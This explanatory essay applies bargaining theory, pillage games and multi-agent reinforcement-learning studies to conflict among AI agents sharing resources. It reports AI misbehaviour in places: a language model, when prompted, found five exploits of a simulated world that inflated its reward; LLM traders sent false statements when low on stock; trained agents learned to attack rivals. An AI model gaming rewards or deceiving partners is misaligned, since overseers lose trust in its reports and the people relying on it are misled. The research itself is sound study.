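Powell calculated how the risk of war grows with the mismatch. He assumed that each side's cost of fighting could be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory, with every value equally likely. If d is the gap between a side's chance of winning and the share it already holds, the probability of war is d − d² for gaps of up to one half, and a quarter for larger gaps. When A holds 70 per cent of the territory and each side is equally likely to win, the gap is 0.2 and the probability of war is 16 per cent. With no gap, the probability is zero. The exact percentages depend on his assumption about costs, but the risk is lowest at a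 gap of zero regardless of that assumption.

The result depends on the agents bargaining before they take anything. In an earlier model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, one state seizes what it likes and the other must accept the loss or fight. The probability of war in that model does not depend on the balance of power. Programs that can seize hours before negotiating may be closer to this case, so matching their holdings to their power might do less to prevent a fight.

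Private information also limits how well anyone can predict a particular dispute. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, A always makes the same offer, and whether a fight follows depends on a fact about B that A cannot observe.

### Goods that agents cannot divide

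Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. Suppose that A and B both want the only administrator account on the cluster, which is worth 100 to whoever holds it. Fearon doubted that such cases explain many wars, because one side can usually compensate the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia dons, for example, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. A coin toss for the account would give each agent an expected value of 50, compared with 40 from a fight.

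But the agent that loses the toss has nothing and can still expect 40 from fighting, so the toss keeps the peace only if the loser honours the result. Taking turns has the same weakness, since the agent that holds the account today may refuse to hand it over tomorrow. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible goods are a form of commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war.

### When power is shifting

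A commitment problem can prevent a bargain even when both sides have full information and can divide the resource in any proportion. Suppose that A and B share a resource worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 tomorrow.

If A fights today, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. To prevent that, B can let A have all of today's pie, which is worth 1. But tomorrow A will expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a fight, so B will have no reason to give it more than 0.2. The best peace that B can credibly offer is therefore worth 1.2 to A, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting today, so A attacks.

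Both would do better if B gave A all of today's pie and 0.4 of tomorrow's. A would get 1.4 instead of the 1.3 it expects from fighting, and B would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But B will be the stronger side tomorrow, so A cannot count on getting the 0.4. If power did not shift, A would still expect 0.6 from a fight tomorrow, and B would have to give it at least that much. Peace could then be worth up to 1.6 to A.

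Fearon argued that this inability to commit, not the growth of a rival's power in itself, can make a preventive war rational. The speed of the change also matters. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5 instead of 0.3, peace would be worth 1.4 and A would have no reason to attack. If A could instead count on a custom of sharing equally whatever the two sides save by not fighting, it would get 0.3 tomorrow rather than 0.2, and attacking would no longer leave it better off.

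Fearon and Powell wrote about states, but their arithmetic also applies to AI agents whose capabilities grow at different speeds. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and B is about to switch to a better model that will permanently cut A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3. If there are two pies to share, one in each period, A expects 0.9 from fighting now and up to 1.2 from peace, so it waits. With five pies, A expects 2.4 from fighting and at most 2.1 from peace, so it attacks. The danger comes from the agent that expects to fall behind, even if the other does not want to fight. A contract or code that B could not escape later would remove A's reason to attack. Without one, AI agents may find it harder than states to avoid a fight, because an upgrade can change their relative strength overnight, leaving little time to compensate the agent that is falling behind.

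Concessions can shift power as well. Powell's 1996 model assumes that they do not, but *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1997) considers disputes over things like territory, which can make the state that holds them militarily stronger. Computing time can do the same for agents that can use it to attack. In the opening example, A could avoid a fight by giving B ten hours. If that raises B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, B now expects 50 from a fight while holding 40, and it can demand ten more. A may therefore prefer to fight before the first transfer.

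### When victory lasts

A was more willing to attack with five pies than with two because the future was longer. Axelrod argued that a long future helps cooperation, but in his tournaments no player could eliminate another, so a defector still had to face the other player's response. If a victory lasts, a longer future also makes winning more valuable.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show this with two equally strong agents and two periods. In each period the agents arm and then either settle or fight. A fight destroys part of the resource in both periods, but it also removes the loser, so the winner never has to arm again. Suppose there are 100 hours in each period, decisiveness is 1 and 90 per cent of the hours survive a fight. If the agents settle today, each gets 50 hours now and keeps 27.5 tomorrow, after spending 22.5 of its 50 on weapons. If they fight today, each has an even chance of getting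 90 hours in each period, or 45 per period on average. The hours spent on today's weapons are the same either way, because the agents arm before they choose.

An agent that gives tomorrow a fifth of the weight of today values settling at 55.5 and fighting at 54, so it settles. An agent that cares equally about both periods values settling at 77.5 and fighting at 90. In general, if s is the fraction of the resource that survives a fight, λ is the weight on tomorrow and m is decisiveness, both agents prefer to fight when

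s > (1 + λ)/(1 + λ + λm/2)

Greater patience lowers this threshold. Greater decisiveness also lowers it, because it makes armed peace use up more resources and makes getting rid of the rival more attractive. The agents in this model fight because they cannot make a binding agreement now about how much they will arm later, even though no agent is mistaken or misinformed.

### Peace without arms

Even when bargaining succeeds, it usually produces armed peace. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also consider a single period in which two agents contest everything they produce. Suppose each has 50 hours, decisiveness is 1 and a fight would destroy 40 per cent of their output. If they fight, each spends 25 hours on weapons and expects to get 15 units of output. If they instead divide the output according to their chances of winning, each gets 25, but they arm just as heavily because weapons still determine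 the shares. If they agree to split equally what they save by not fighting, weapons affect the shares less, so each spends 18.75 hours on them and gets 31.25. If neither armed, each would get 50.

Giving up weapons altogether is harder. In the model of Garfinkel and Syropoulos, agents decide at the same moment how much to arm and whether to attack, so an unarmed agent has no defence, and an attacker with only a few weapons can take everything open to seizure. If all 100 hours are at stake and 60 would survive an attack, no division is safe, because the two agents cannot both hold 60. If only 40 would survive, an even split is safe, but a split of 70 and 30 is not, because the poorer agent gains by attacking. A transfer of ten hours to the poorer agent would remove that gain. They find that, in general, transfers can widen the range of starting positions from which peace is possible, but only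 if unarmed peace would already be possible between sufficiently equal agents.

Repetition can make up for some of this. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023, revised 2025) models two equal states that meet repeatedly. In each period they arm, see each other's weapons, and then settle or fight. The model favours peace by assuming that diplomacy always finds the best arrangement the two can sustain. Suppose they share 100 hours per period and a fight destroys nothing. Unarmed peace gives each side 50 hours every period. A state that breaks the peace by arming gets almost 100 once, but only 25 in every later period, because the other side then arms and fights. Unarmed peace therefore holds if each side values the next period at least two thirds as much as the present one. If a fight destroys a fifth of the resource, valuing the next period half as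 much is enough.

But when the winner of a fight can sometimes spend resources to eliminate the loser for good, war becomes unavoidable if the states are patient enough. They keep the peace while elimination is impossible, then arm heavily and fight as soon as it becomes possible. The survivor holds everything and no longer needs weapons. Until the war, the states can seem to be cooperating stably, so a long peace would be weak evidence that it will last.

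Caro-Burnett and colleagues also considered temporary elimination. If the loser eventually returns, sufficiently patient states can again live in peace without arms, because a state that breaks the peace will one day face a rival able to punish it. Less patient states may go through repeated cycles of peace, war and recovery. For software agents, elimination could be either temporary or permanent. A program is hard to eliminate permanently if its owner can restore it from a backup, but it may never return if it loses its only copy or its access to the resource.

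Weapons can help keep the peace in this model. In some cases the states stay unarmed while elimination is impossible and arm when it becomes possible, because weapons make each a less tempting target. They may also arm when the disputed resource becomes unusually valuable and disarm when its value falls. But preventing every war can require so many weapons that both states do better to accept an occasional war. The model covers only two states and leaves out coalitions, which Caro-Burnett and colleagues expect could make cooperation easier or harder.

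## Many agents whose wealth is their strength: the pillage game

With three agents, two can defend each other against the strongest or combine to rob the third. Models of two-agent bargaining leave this out. *Pillage and property*, by the economist James Jordan (2006), models Hobbesian anarchy in terms of coalitions. In a pillage game, any coalition can take from any weaker one without losing wealth or risking failure. In Jordan's leading version, a coalition's strength is its members' total wealth, so every theft also changes who can rob whom next. In Hirshleifer's terms, decisiveness is infinite. A side with 51 hours can take everything from a side with 49, while two equal sides can take nothing from each other.

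Agents can force a change from one division to another if those who would gain from it together hold more beforehand than those who would lose. Agents whose holdings would stay the same take no part. For example, if A has 40 hours of computing time, B has 35 and C has 25, then A and B can take everything C has, because their combined 75 hours is more than C's 25. They can share it so that each ends up with 50.

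### Which divisions last

Only two kinds of division are safe from every possible theft, one in which a single agent holds everything and one in which two agents hold half each. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) gives a short proof. If an agent holds something but less than half of the total, the others together hold more than half and can rob it. If an agent holds more than half but not everything, it can rob the others. An equal split among three agents fails because any two have 66.7 hours against the third's 33.3. An equal split among the ten agents on the cluster fails for the same reason.

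This test counts every theft that would bring an immediate gain, even if the thief would soon lose the proceeds. Jordan used a less demanding idea, the stable set, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944. A stable set is a collection of divisions that meets two conditions:

- Starting from a division in the set, no coalition can gain by forcing a change to another division in the set.
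- Starting from any division outside the set, some coalition can gain by forcing a change to a division in the set.

With three agents and 100 hours, the stable set consists of the divisions (100, 0, 0), (50, 50, 0) and (50, 25, 25), with the shares in any order. The surprising division is the last, where, for example, A has 50 and B and C have 25 each. A cannot take everything, and B and C cannot rob A, because B and C together also have 50. B cannot take C's hours to draw level with A, because B and C are equally strong. Every change to another division in the set either ends in a tie or pits a weaker side against a stronger one.

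The second condition holds too. If A has more than 50 hours, it can take everything. If all three have less than 50, the two richest can rob the third and end up with 50 each. If A has exactly 50 and B has more than C, B can take what C has, which also leaves A and B with 50 each and C with nothing. These cases cover every division outside the set.

Jordan proved that this is the only stable set for three agents and that the pattern holds for any number. *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2017) restates the theorem: the stable divisions are those in which each agent holds either nothing or the whole amount halved some number of times. All ten agents on the cluster can therefore keep something, but not equal amounts. The most equal stable division that includes everyone gives 12.5 hours to six agents and 6.25 to the other four.

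### Why the small agents defend each other

When A has 50 hours and B and C have 25 each, A is strong enough to rob B if C stays out. A would then have 75 hours and could take C's 25 too. If C foresees this, it sides with B, and their combined 50 hours are enough to stop A. C helps because it would be the next victim, so it needs neither loyalty to B nor a reward.

Companies sometimes strengthen an ally for similar reasons. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) gives the example of Google, which sold patents to the phone maker HTC when Apple was suing manufacturers that used Google's Android system. Days later, HTC started its own patent case against Apple.

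The protection depends on C's foresight. Jordan showed that the whole stable set still holds when agents look ahead, provided they share expectations about what follows each theft and bystanders choose sides accordingly. Dutta and Vohra considered agents that plan their own thefts several steps ahead but stay neutral until somebody robs them. Among three such agents, the division 50, 25, 25 no longer holds, because A can rob B and C one after the other. Only the divisions that nobody can attack remain stable.

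With four agents, would-be robbers' distrust of each other can also prevent a raid, even if bystanders stay neutral. Each agent starts with 25 hours. If A and B rob D and share the proceeds equally, they have 37.5 each and C has 25. Either of them could then rob C alone, which would bring it to 62.5, and go on to rob its former partner. A raid by three agents on the fourth has the same problem, because two of the three can turn on the other. Dutta and Vohra find that the initial equal split holds if agents expect each raider to take the best opportunity open to it, including acting alone. It can fail if A and B expect each other to keep sharing evenly until both have 50. The inability to make binding promises, which can cause a fight between two agents, therefore prevents one here.

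### How fragile the peace is

Small accidental transfers can upset a division in the stable set. If one hour passes from C to A, the holdings change from 50, 25, 25 to 51, 25, 24, and A can take everything. If A loses an hour to B instead, they become 49, 26, 25, and any two agents can rob the third. An even split between two agents is just as easily upset. In the three-agent game, the only division that recovers from every small shock is the one in which a single agent holds everything, since that agent can take back whatever it loses.

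*Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) extends the pillage game to agents that produce and finds that the balance of power is still typically too delicate to support every efficient division.

It also matters that seizing wealth uses up no resources in this game. When two agents rob the third in an equal three-way split, each gains 16.7 hours. If the raid used up more than 16.7 hours for each of them, they would leave the third agent alone. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, suggest that this assumption fits best when everyone knows who is stronger. One of their examples is merchant ships that surrender to pirates without a fight. So a lack of fighting in a pillage game may only mean that the victims have given up.

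The results also depend on the source of strength. Rowat and Kerber compare several rules for determining strength, including some that Jordan had already studied. The table shows the stable divisions of 100 hours among three agents. The shares in each division can go to the agents in any order.

| What makes a coalition strong | Stable divisions |
|---|---|
| Its members' total wealth | 100, 0, 0; 50, 50, 0; 50, 25, 25 |
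| The sum of the square roots of its members' wealth | 100, 0, 0; 50, 50, 0; 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 |
| Its size, with wealth deciding ties | 50, 50, 0 |
| The wealth of its richest member | 100, 0, 0; 50, 50, 0; 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| Its size and wealth multiplied, each raised to a fixed power | No stable set exists |

When strength depends first on a coalition's size, no single agent can hold everything, because the other two can combine and rob it. An equal split among three agents survives only when a coalition is no stronger than its richest member, because two agents then gain no strength by joining forces. Under that rule, an even split among the ten agents on the cluster would survive too. Equality fails in Jordan's leading version because agents can pool their strength, which also lets B and C resist A.

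In Jung's version of the game, agents can combine their strength only if they meet in the same region. When agents do not look ahead, this restriction adds divisions such as 60, 20, 20 to the stable set, provided that the two poorer agents are in different regions. Jung considers such divisions implausible because the richest agent is strong enough to rob the others one at a time. With four agents and two regions, no stable set exists. If agents do look ahead, distance does not affect which divisions of wealth last.

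In these examples the agents differ only in wealth. Mackenzie and colleagues also let agents differ in strength apart from their wealth, and found that a game could then have more than one stable set. In one example, a powerful agent can rob three weaker ones at almost any division of the wealth, but at four divisions the three together are exactly as strong as it is. Two of the four belong to one stable set and two to another, so knowing everyone's strength is not enough to predict which divisions will last. The number of stable sets can grow with the number of agents, and there can be eight with ten agents. The agents would presumably need a convention to choose among the sets, like the driftwood gatherers in Yorkshire.

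### When strength does not depend on wealth

In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, theft does not make the thief stronger, because a fixed ranking decides who can take from whom. The order therefore recovers from small shocks. If a weak agent obtains an hour that a stronger one wants, the stronger one takes it back. The order still rests on domination, and Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without a limit on consumption, the strongest agent would take everything.

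They compare this order with a market. In one example, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while merchants own gold and want one house each. In a market, the richest merchant gets its favourite house, and each of the others, in order of wealth, gets its favourite among those left. If the merchants can take houses by force instead, and the richest are also the strongest, each ends up with the same house as in the market. Strength determines who gets what in the jungle, as initial wealth does in trade.

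Coalitions can reverse the ranking. Dutta and Vohra discuss a 2008 model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which each agent has a fixed amount of power. A coalition with more than half of the ruling group's power can expel the rest, who get nothing and play no further part. The remaining members share the resource in proportion to their power.

Suppose four agents have powers of 2, 4, 6 and 8. No pair can last, because the stronger member would expel the weaker. The trio of 2, 4 and 8 cannot last, because the 8 outweighs the other two combined. The other three trios last because no member alone can expel the other two. Some pairs could expel the third member, but the weaker of the pair knows that it would be next. Members get larger shares when the group's total power is smaller, so the agents with 2, 4 and 6 do best together. They hold 12 of the 20 units of power, so they can expel the agent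 with 8, which ends up with nothing here although it would come first in the jungle.

### When an enforced market does better

The jungle's outcome is efficient, but it can leave large gains unused. A strong agent might take a computing slot that is worth 10 to it and 30 to a weaker agent. If they cannot pay each other, giving up the slot hurts the strong agent. With enforceable payments, the weaker agent could buy the slot for 20, and both would be better off by 10.

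*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) compares the two systems in general. In its market, people trade voluntarily under public enforcement of property and contracts. In its jungle, stronger people dictate the trades of weaker ones, and nobody pays compensation. People first choose an occupation, which determines what they can produce and consume. In the jungle, they choose before learning their place in the hierarchy. Every ranking is equally likely, and nobody can improve their chances by investing in strength.

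If people have the same occupations in both systems, the market's total benefit is at least as large as the jungle's, and under weak assumptions it is larger. The comparison is harder when people choose occupations freely, because they may choose differently in each system. Carbajal and colleagues prove that the market's total benefit is still at least as large if every occupation available in the jungle is also available in the market and no individual can change market prices by trading differently or switching occupation.

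Some people can be worse off even when the total is larger. Carbajal and colleagues prove that if people are identical, each does at least as well in the market as in a jungle where all choose the same occupation, even if individuals can affect prices. When people differ, some may prefer the jungle, particularly if exclusion, stigma or force keeps them out of occupations in the market, or if others can rig prices against them. Carbajal and colleagues cite research in eastern Congo which found that some forms of rule by armed groups improved household welfare.

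These results give a strong reason to want enforcement, but they do not show that it is worthwhile however much it takes from the agents. In the model, neither coercion in the jungle nor property rights in the market uses up resources. A ruler who kept 40 of the cluster's 100 hours for enforcing contracts could easily take more from the agents than they gained from trade. The jungle's disadvantage also shrinks if agents can make reliable payments without a ruler.

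### How power settles over time

The ranking may change if agents can invest in strength. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024), a paper for the 2025 American Economic Association meeting, models a society in which power builds up over generations. Each player inherits power from a predecessor, loses some of it to depreciation and decides how much to add. The players then compete for a resource, and each player's chance of winning depends on the differences between its power and the others'. The faster a player adds power, the harder it becomes to add more.

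Papazyan finds three kinds of distribution that can last. A distribution is inclusive if all players share power equally, oligarchic if only some of them share it equally, and dictatorial if one player holds it all. Which one emerges depends on the number of players and how much power each starts with.

An extra unit of power raises a player's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half. In the logistic form of the contest function, each small unit of added power raises a player's probability *p* of winning by about *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *k* measures how much power counts. Among equal players, each one's chance of winning shrinks as their number grows, so the gain falls from 0.25*k* with two players to 0.16*k* with five and 0.09*k* with ten.

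Suppose that when a player builds power just fast enough to offset depreciation, the last unit costs it the equivalent of 0.15*k*. Up to five equal players then find it worthwhile to maintain their power, so an inclusive distribution can last. A player that falls slightly behind still gains by catching up. With six or more equal players, the return is too low for all of them to maintain their power, so equality cannot last.

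If one of ten players gets far enough ahead to have a 50% chance of winning, an extra unit is worth 0.25*k* to it but only about 0.05*k* to each of the other nine. The leader keeps investing and the others give up, which economists call the discouragement effect. A dictatorship can therefore arise when one player starts far enough ahead. If several players start well ahead of the rest but close to one another, they can form an oligarchy, which in this example could have up to five members.

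Competition therefore helps keep power shared in a small society, but Papazyan proves that in a large enough society, power must end up with a few players. Dictators also become stronger as the population grows. In the logistic form, even players with no power have some chance of winning, so a dictator with more rivals needs more power to keep its chance of winning high.

Papazyan attributes this concentration to two standard assumptions: that investing faster costs increasingly more, and that differences in power determine who wins. The main results also hold if players look ahead, unless they are very patient. They also do not require fighting, because the players can bargain over the resource and divide it peacefully. Power could therefore pass to a few agents during a long armed peace.

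## Learning agents in a field of apples

The formal models assume that agents know how to fight and what the consequences would be. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began to study agents that start out knowing neither. These agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, at first randomly, and receives a number called a reward when it achieves something. Training then makes actions that led to more reward, immediately or later, more likely.

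### When firing pays

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced the game Gathering in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Two agents move around a small map and get one point for each apple they collect. A new apple grows in the same place after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to get more apples.

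Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps in worlds that differed in the supply of apples and in how long an agent stayed out of play after being hit. They measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so where apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the rate of firing changed later in training, it almost always rose.

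A simple example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every ten steps and needs ten steps to chase and hit its rival. If the map grows only one apple in that time, two peaceful agents get half an apple each on average.

| Apples grown every ten steps | Length of removal | Apples missed while attacking | Extra apples while alone | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
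| 1 | 50 steps | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2 |
| 1 | 5 steps | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 50 steps | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, each agent already collects as much as it can, so removing the other brings it nothing.

Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the "cost of conflict", but it harms only the victim. In the bargaining models, more damaging fights made peace easier because both sides suffered the damage, whereas in Gathering a longer removal makes a successful attack more valuable.

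Once one agent attacks, the other does better by attacking too. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires gets none. To check the incentives, Leibo and colleagues matched agents trained in harsh worlds against agents trained in plentiful ones. Most of the settings that produced a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

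Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more readily, probably because the extra apples came only after the time spent aiming. Axelrod's argument that a long future supports cooperation did not apply to these agents. They chose each action from what was in view at that moment and kept no record of past attacks, so they could not have learned tit for tat.

Agents also fired more when they had larger neural networks, which turn what an agent sees into a choice of action. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that this held at every level of scarcity. But in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, the same researchers found that larger networks led to more cooperation. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network helped agents learn the harder skill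 in each game, which was hitting a moving rival rather than collecting apples in the first game, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack.

### Overuse, then conflict

Apples in Gathering always grow back, so the agents cannot ruin the supply. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) puts a larger group of agents in an orchard that they can destroy. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of growing an apple if more than four apples remain nearby, 5 per cent if three or four remain, and 1 per cent if one or two remain. If none remain, nothing grows there again until the game resets after 1,000 steps. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

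One agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. To follow what happened in groups, Perolat and colleagues used four measures that later studies adopted:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and close to zero if one agent in a large group collects everything.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. It is about 500 if the harvest is steady all game and about 250 if the apples run out halfway.
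- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to removed by the beam.

The measure of peace counts removals but not threats, so like any count of attacks it cannot distinguish peace from domination.

Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 games, the apples stayed plentiful. The agents learned to head for the densest patches and stopped firing because it brought them no benefit. Then, though still at peace, they became so good at harvesting that they overused the apples. At the worst point, the apples were gone about halfway through each game, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.

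The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games because the agents had learned to remove rivals with the beam, rather than to pick with restraint. They first learned to fire when apples were scarce, since removing a rival left more for them, and then did so even as apples became more abundant. This left fewer agents picking at any moment, so the apples could grow back. Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace kept falling. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents frequently exhausted the apples.

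Some conflict therefore left the group better off, as in *Continuing Conflict*. But the apple gatherers had no way to limit conflict to a useful amount. Late in training, an agent did better by firing no matter what the others did, so in equilibrium all of them fire. The average harvest would have been highest if seven agents had refrained from firing.

### Owners and outsiders

Perolat and colleagues then let only one of twelve agents fire. It learned to guard a small territory, kept the apples there healthy and collected more than the others, who stripped the rest of the map. It could leave apples unpicked because no other agent would take them. This is close to Locke's case for property, except that the agent held its territory because it had the only weapon.

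When all twelve agents could fire, how evenly they divided the rewards depended on the layout of the walls. On maps divided into regions with a single entrance each, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally fertile, but never did if one region was richer than the rest. Extra entrances or open ground removed the advantage, because no agent could guard a region for long.

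Lobster fishers and people in similar laboratory games have also divided a resource into territories, but people can negotiate over the borders. The apple gatherers could not communicate or tell their rivals apart, so they had no way to punish a particular offender or build a reputation. They therefore lacked much of what might keep the peace among real agents.

### Territory in Melting Pot

Agents that have trained only with each other may simply have adapted to each other's habits. DeepMind's test suite Melting Pot addresses this by training a group in one environment and then mixing it with unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes three environments about territory. Agents claim walls by painting them, and each wall pays its owner about one point every 100 steps once the paint has dried. Two hits from a beam destroy a wall permanently, and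 two hits on an agent remove it for the rest of the game and free all its walls.

In Inside Out, five agents move inwards through a maze that changes each game, so they have to settle new borders without speaking. In Open, nine agents start close together, some distance from any walls. In Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms, which makes a peaceful division obvious and easy to keep. But if an agent breaks into a neighbour's room, it leaves its own undefended, which gives its other neighbours reason to invade. Every wall destroyed on the way is lost to everyone.

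Some tests add an aggressive stranger. Agapiou and colleagues made this agent aggressive by training it among others that received a bonus for firing, though it was not itself rewarded for attacking. Another test replaces one agent with a neighbour that does nothing. Whoever takes over the idle neighbour's walls may end up with more than it can defend, which gives the others a reason to attack. One member's weakness can therefore upset a peace that depends on a balance of holdings, much as in the pillage game.

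These environments make conflict possible but do not by themselves show what agents will do. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports on a competition that included Rooms and attracted more than 600 participants. In one recorded game, two agents from the same entry killed the only outsider and then shared the territory. In the pillage game, two such raiders would have had reason to turn on each other. These two did not, presumably because the contest scored each entry by the average return of its own agents. High-scoring entries often left the outsiders with little.

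The winning entry used hand-written rules for each environment, including a way to tell its own agents from strangers. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues later found, in *Beyond the high score* (2025), that the top entries were more likely to do well on tests that did not require cooperative abilities. A high score in the contest is therefore poor evidence that an agent can keep the peace.

### What later experiments found

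The finding about overuse has held up well. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the orchard in faster software and varied how much weight agents gave to each other's apples. At a weight of 0, an agent counts only its own apples, and at 1 it counts everyone's equally. The table shows the agents' returns on an open map and on a map with two rooms, each with a single entrance that an agent can defend with its beam.

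| Weight on others' apples | Open map | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 |

Selfish agents left fewer than two apples on either map. Walls helped once agents cared a little about each other. Placing a weight of 0.25 on each other's welfare more than doubled the return on the map with two rooms but barely changed it on the open map. Walls also limited the damage from selfish agents. On the open map, one selfish agent could ruin the harvest for a group of cooperators by taking the last apple in each patch, while more than one was needed to ruin it on the map with two rooms.

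The recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw looks less dependable, because selfish agents in the rebuilt orchard did almost as badly in a room they could have protected by force as they did in the open. However, Guo and colleagues used a different training method. They also measured cooperation by the apples left, not by how often agents fired, so it is unclear whether the agents never learned to exclude one another or fought without saving the apples.

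Recent papers also disagree about how to explain the recovery in the 2017 study. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes agents adopting more sustainable ways of harvesting in the last phase. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. The original results favour the second explanation, since agents fired the beam more as the harvest recovered, and the orchard did much worse when they had no beam.

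Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, returned to Gathering with far more capable systems, the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote programs to control ten agents and revised them three times after seeing the results. When the models saw only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves. When they also saw scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. The peaceful programs gathered only slightly more apples per step: 4.59 against 4.58 for Gemini, and 3.53 against 3.47 for Claude.

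This does not show that capable rivals would choose peace, because all ten agents ran the same program and the models had instructions to maximise the average reward. An attack would only have moved apples from one copy of the program to another. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) points out that sharing a program turns the dilemma into a coordination problem.

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Gallego repeated the comparisons in which Leibo and colleagues varied the supply of apples and the size of the network, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the link between scarcity and aggression. Like the Wolfpack results, however, they give reason to doubt that capability has a fixed effect. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) examined a different kind of competition, over access to a resource of limited capacity, and found that sophistication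 could help or harm depending on the capacity available per agent.

### From trained game agents to language models

Trained game agents are useful evidence about incentives. Gathering shows that agents can learn to attack even when nobody rewards them for attacking and they have no concept of an enemy. Any agent that learns from its own rewards, living or artificial, might also find that it can gain by attacking.

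These results are much weaker evidence about how agents built on language models will behave. The result about network size probably transfers least. The networks in Gathering were small, typically two layers of 32 units, and needed long practice to learn to aim. A language model can read the rules and plan an attack in its first game. It can also propose a division of the apples, which the 2017 agents could not do. Greater ability makes both attacking and proposing a division easier, so it matters more which one the model's training and instructions lead it to choose.

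*OpenSocialJax* (2026) placed five agents run by the language model GPT-6-Luna in two environments of this kind. Some were told to care about the whole group, and others were told that the other agents' earnings did not matter to them. The payoffs still formed a social dilemma, so the conflict of interest does not depend on how agents learn. But a few lines of text determined which agents cooperated, whereas in Gathering that took millions of training steps.

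Scarcity may matter to language models too. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that in a simulated market, the odds of a misaligned message, such as a false statement to a trading partner, were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. The link was weaker, and no longer statistically clear, when other AI models judged the messages. Misleading a partner is also very different from attacking one, so experiments in which language models share a fishery or can rob each other are a more direct test.

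Language models may also be able to break the rules of the game. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, it found five attacks on the simulated world that raised the reward up to 59-fold and also improved the social scores. The agents of 2017 could only choose among eight moves, so their designers did not have to check whether a good score for peace came from cheating.

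## Language-model agents sharing a fishery

The apple gatherers learned about overuse only by ruining their orchard, and they could not talk to one another. Agents built on language models can read how fast a resource grows back before they touch it, and they can agree on limits. To find out whether they do, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

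1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish one ton at a time at random.
3. A "mayor" announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

Each agent earns $1,000 per ton and has instructions to optimise its long-run income. If fewer than five tons remain, the lake collapses and the run ends. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months, but the instructions do not mention this, so the agents cannot plan to take all the remaining fish in the last month.

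The agents can only fish and talk. They cannot rob or attack each other, so GovSim tests for overuse and not for conflict.

### The arithmetic of a sustainable catch

If the lake holds S tons and the agents catch H, it will hold 2(S − H) next month, up to the limit. The stock does not shrink as long as H is at most half of S. The agents can therefore catch 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each, which comes to 120 tons per agent over 12 months.

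Suppose one agent, Luke, takes 20 tons a month while the other four keep taking 10.

| Month | Fish at the start | Fish the agents ask for | Fish left before regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

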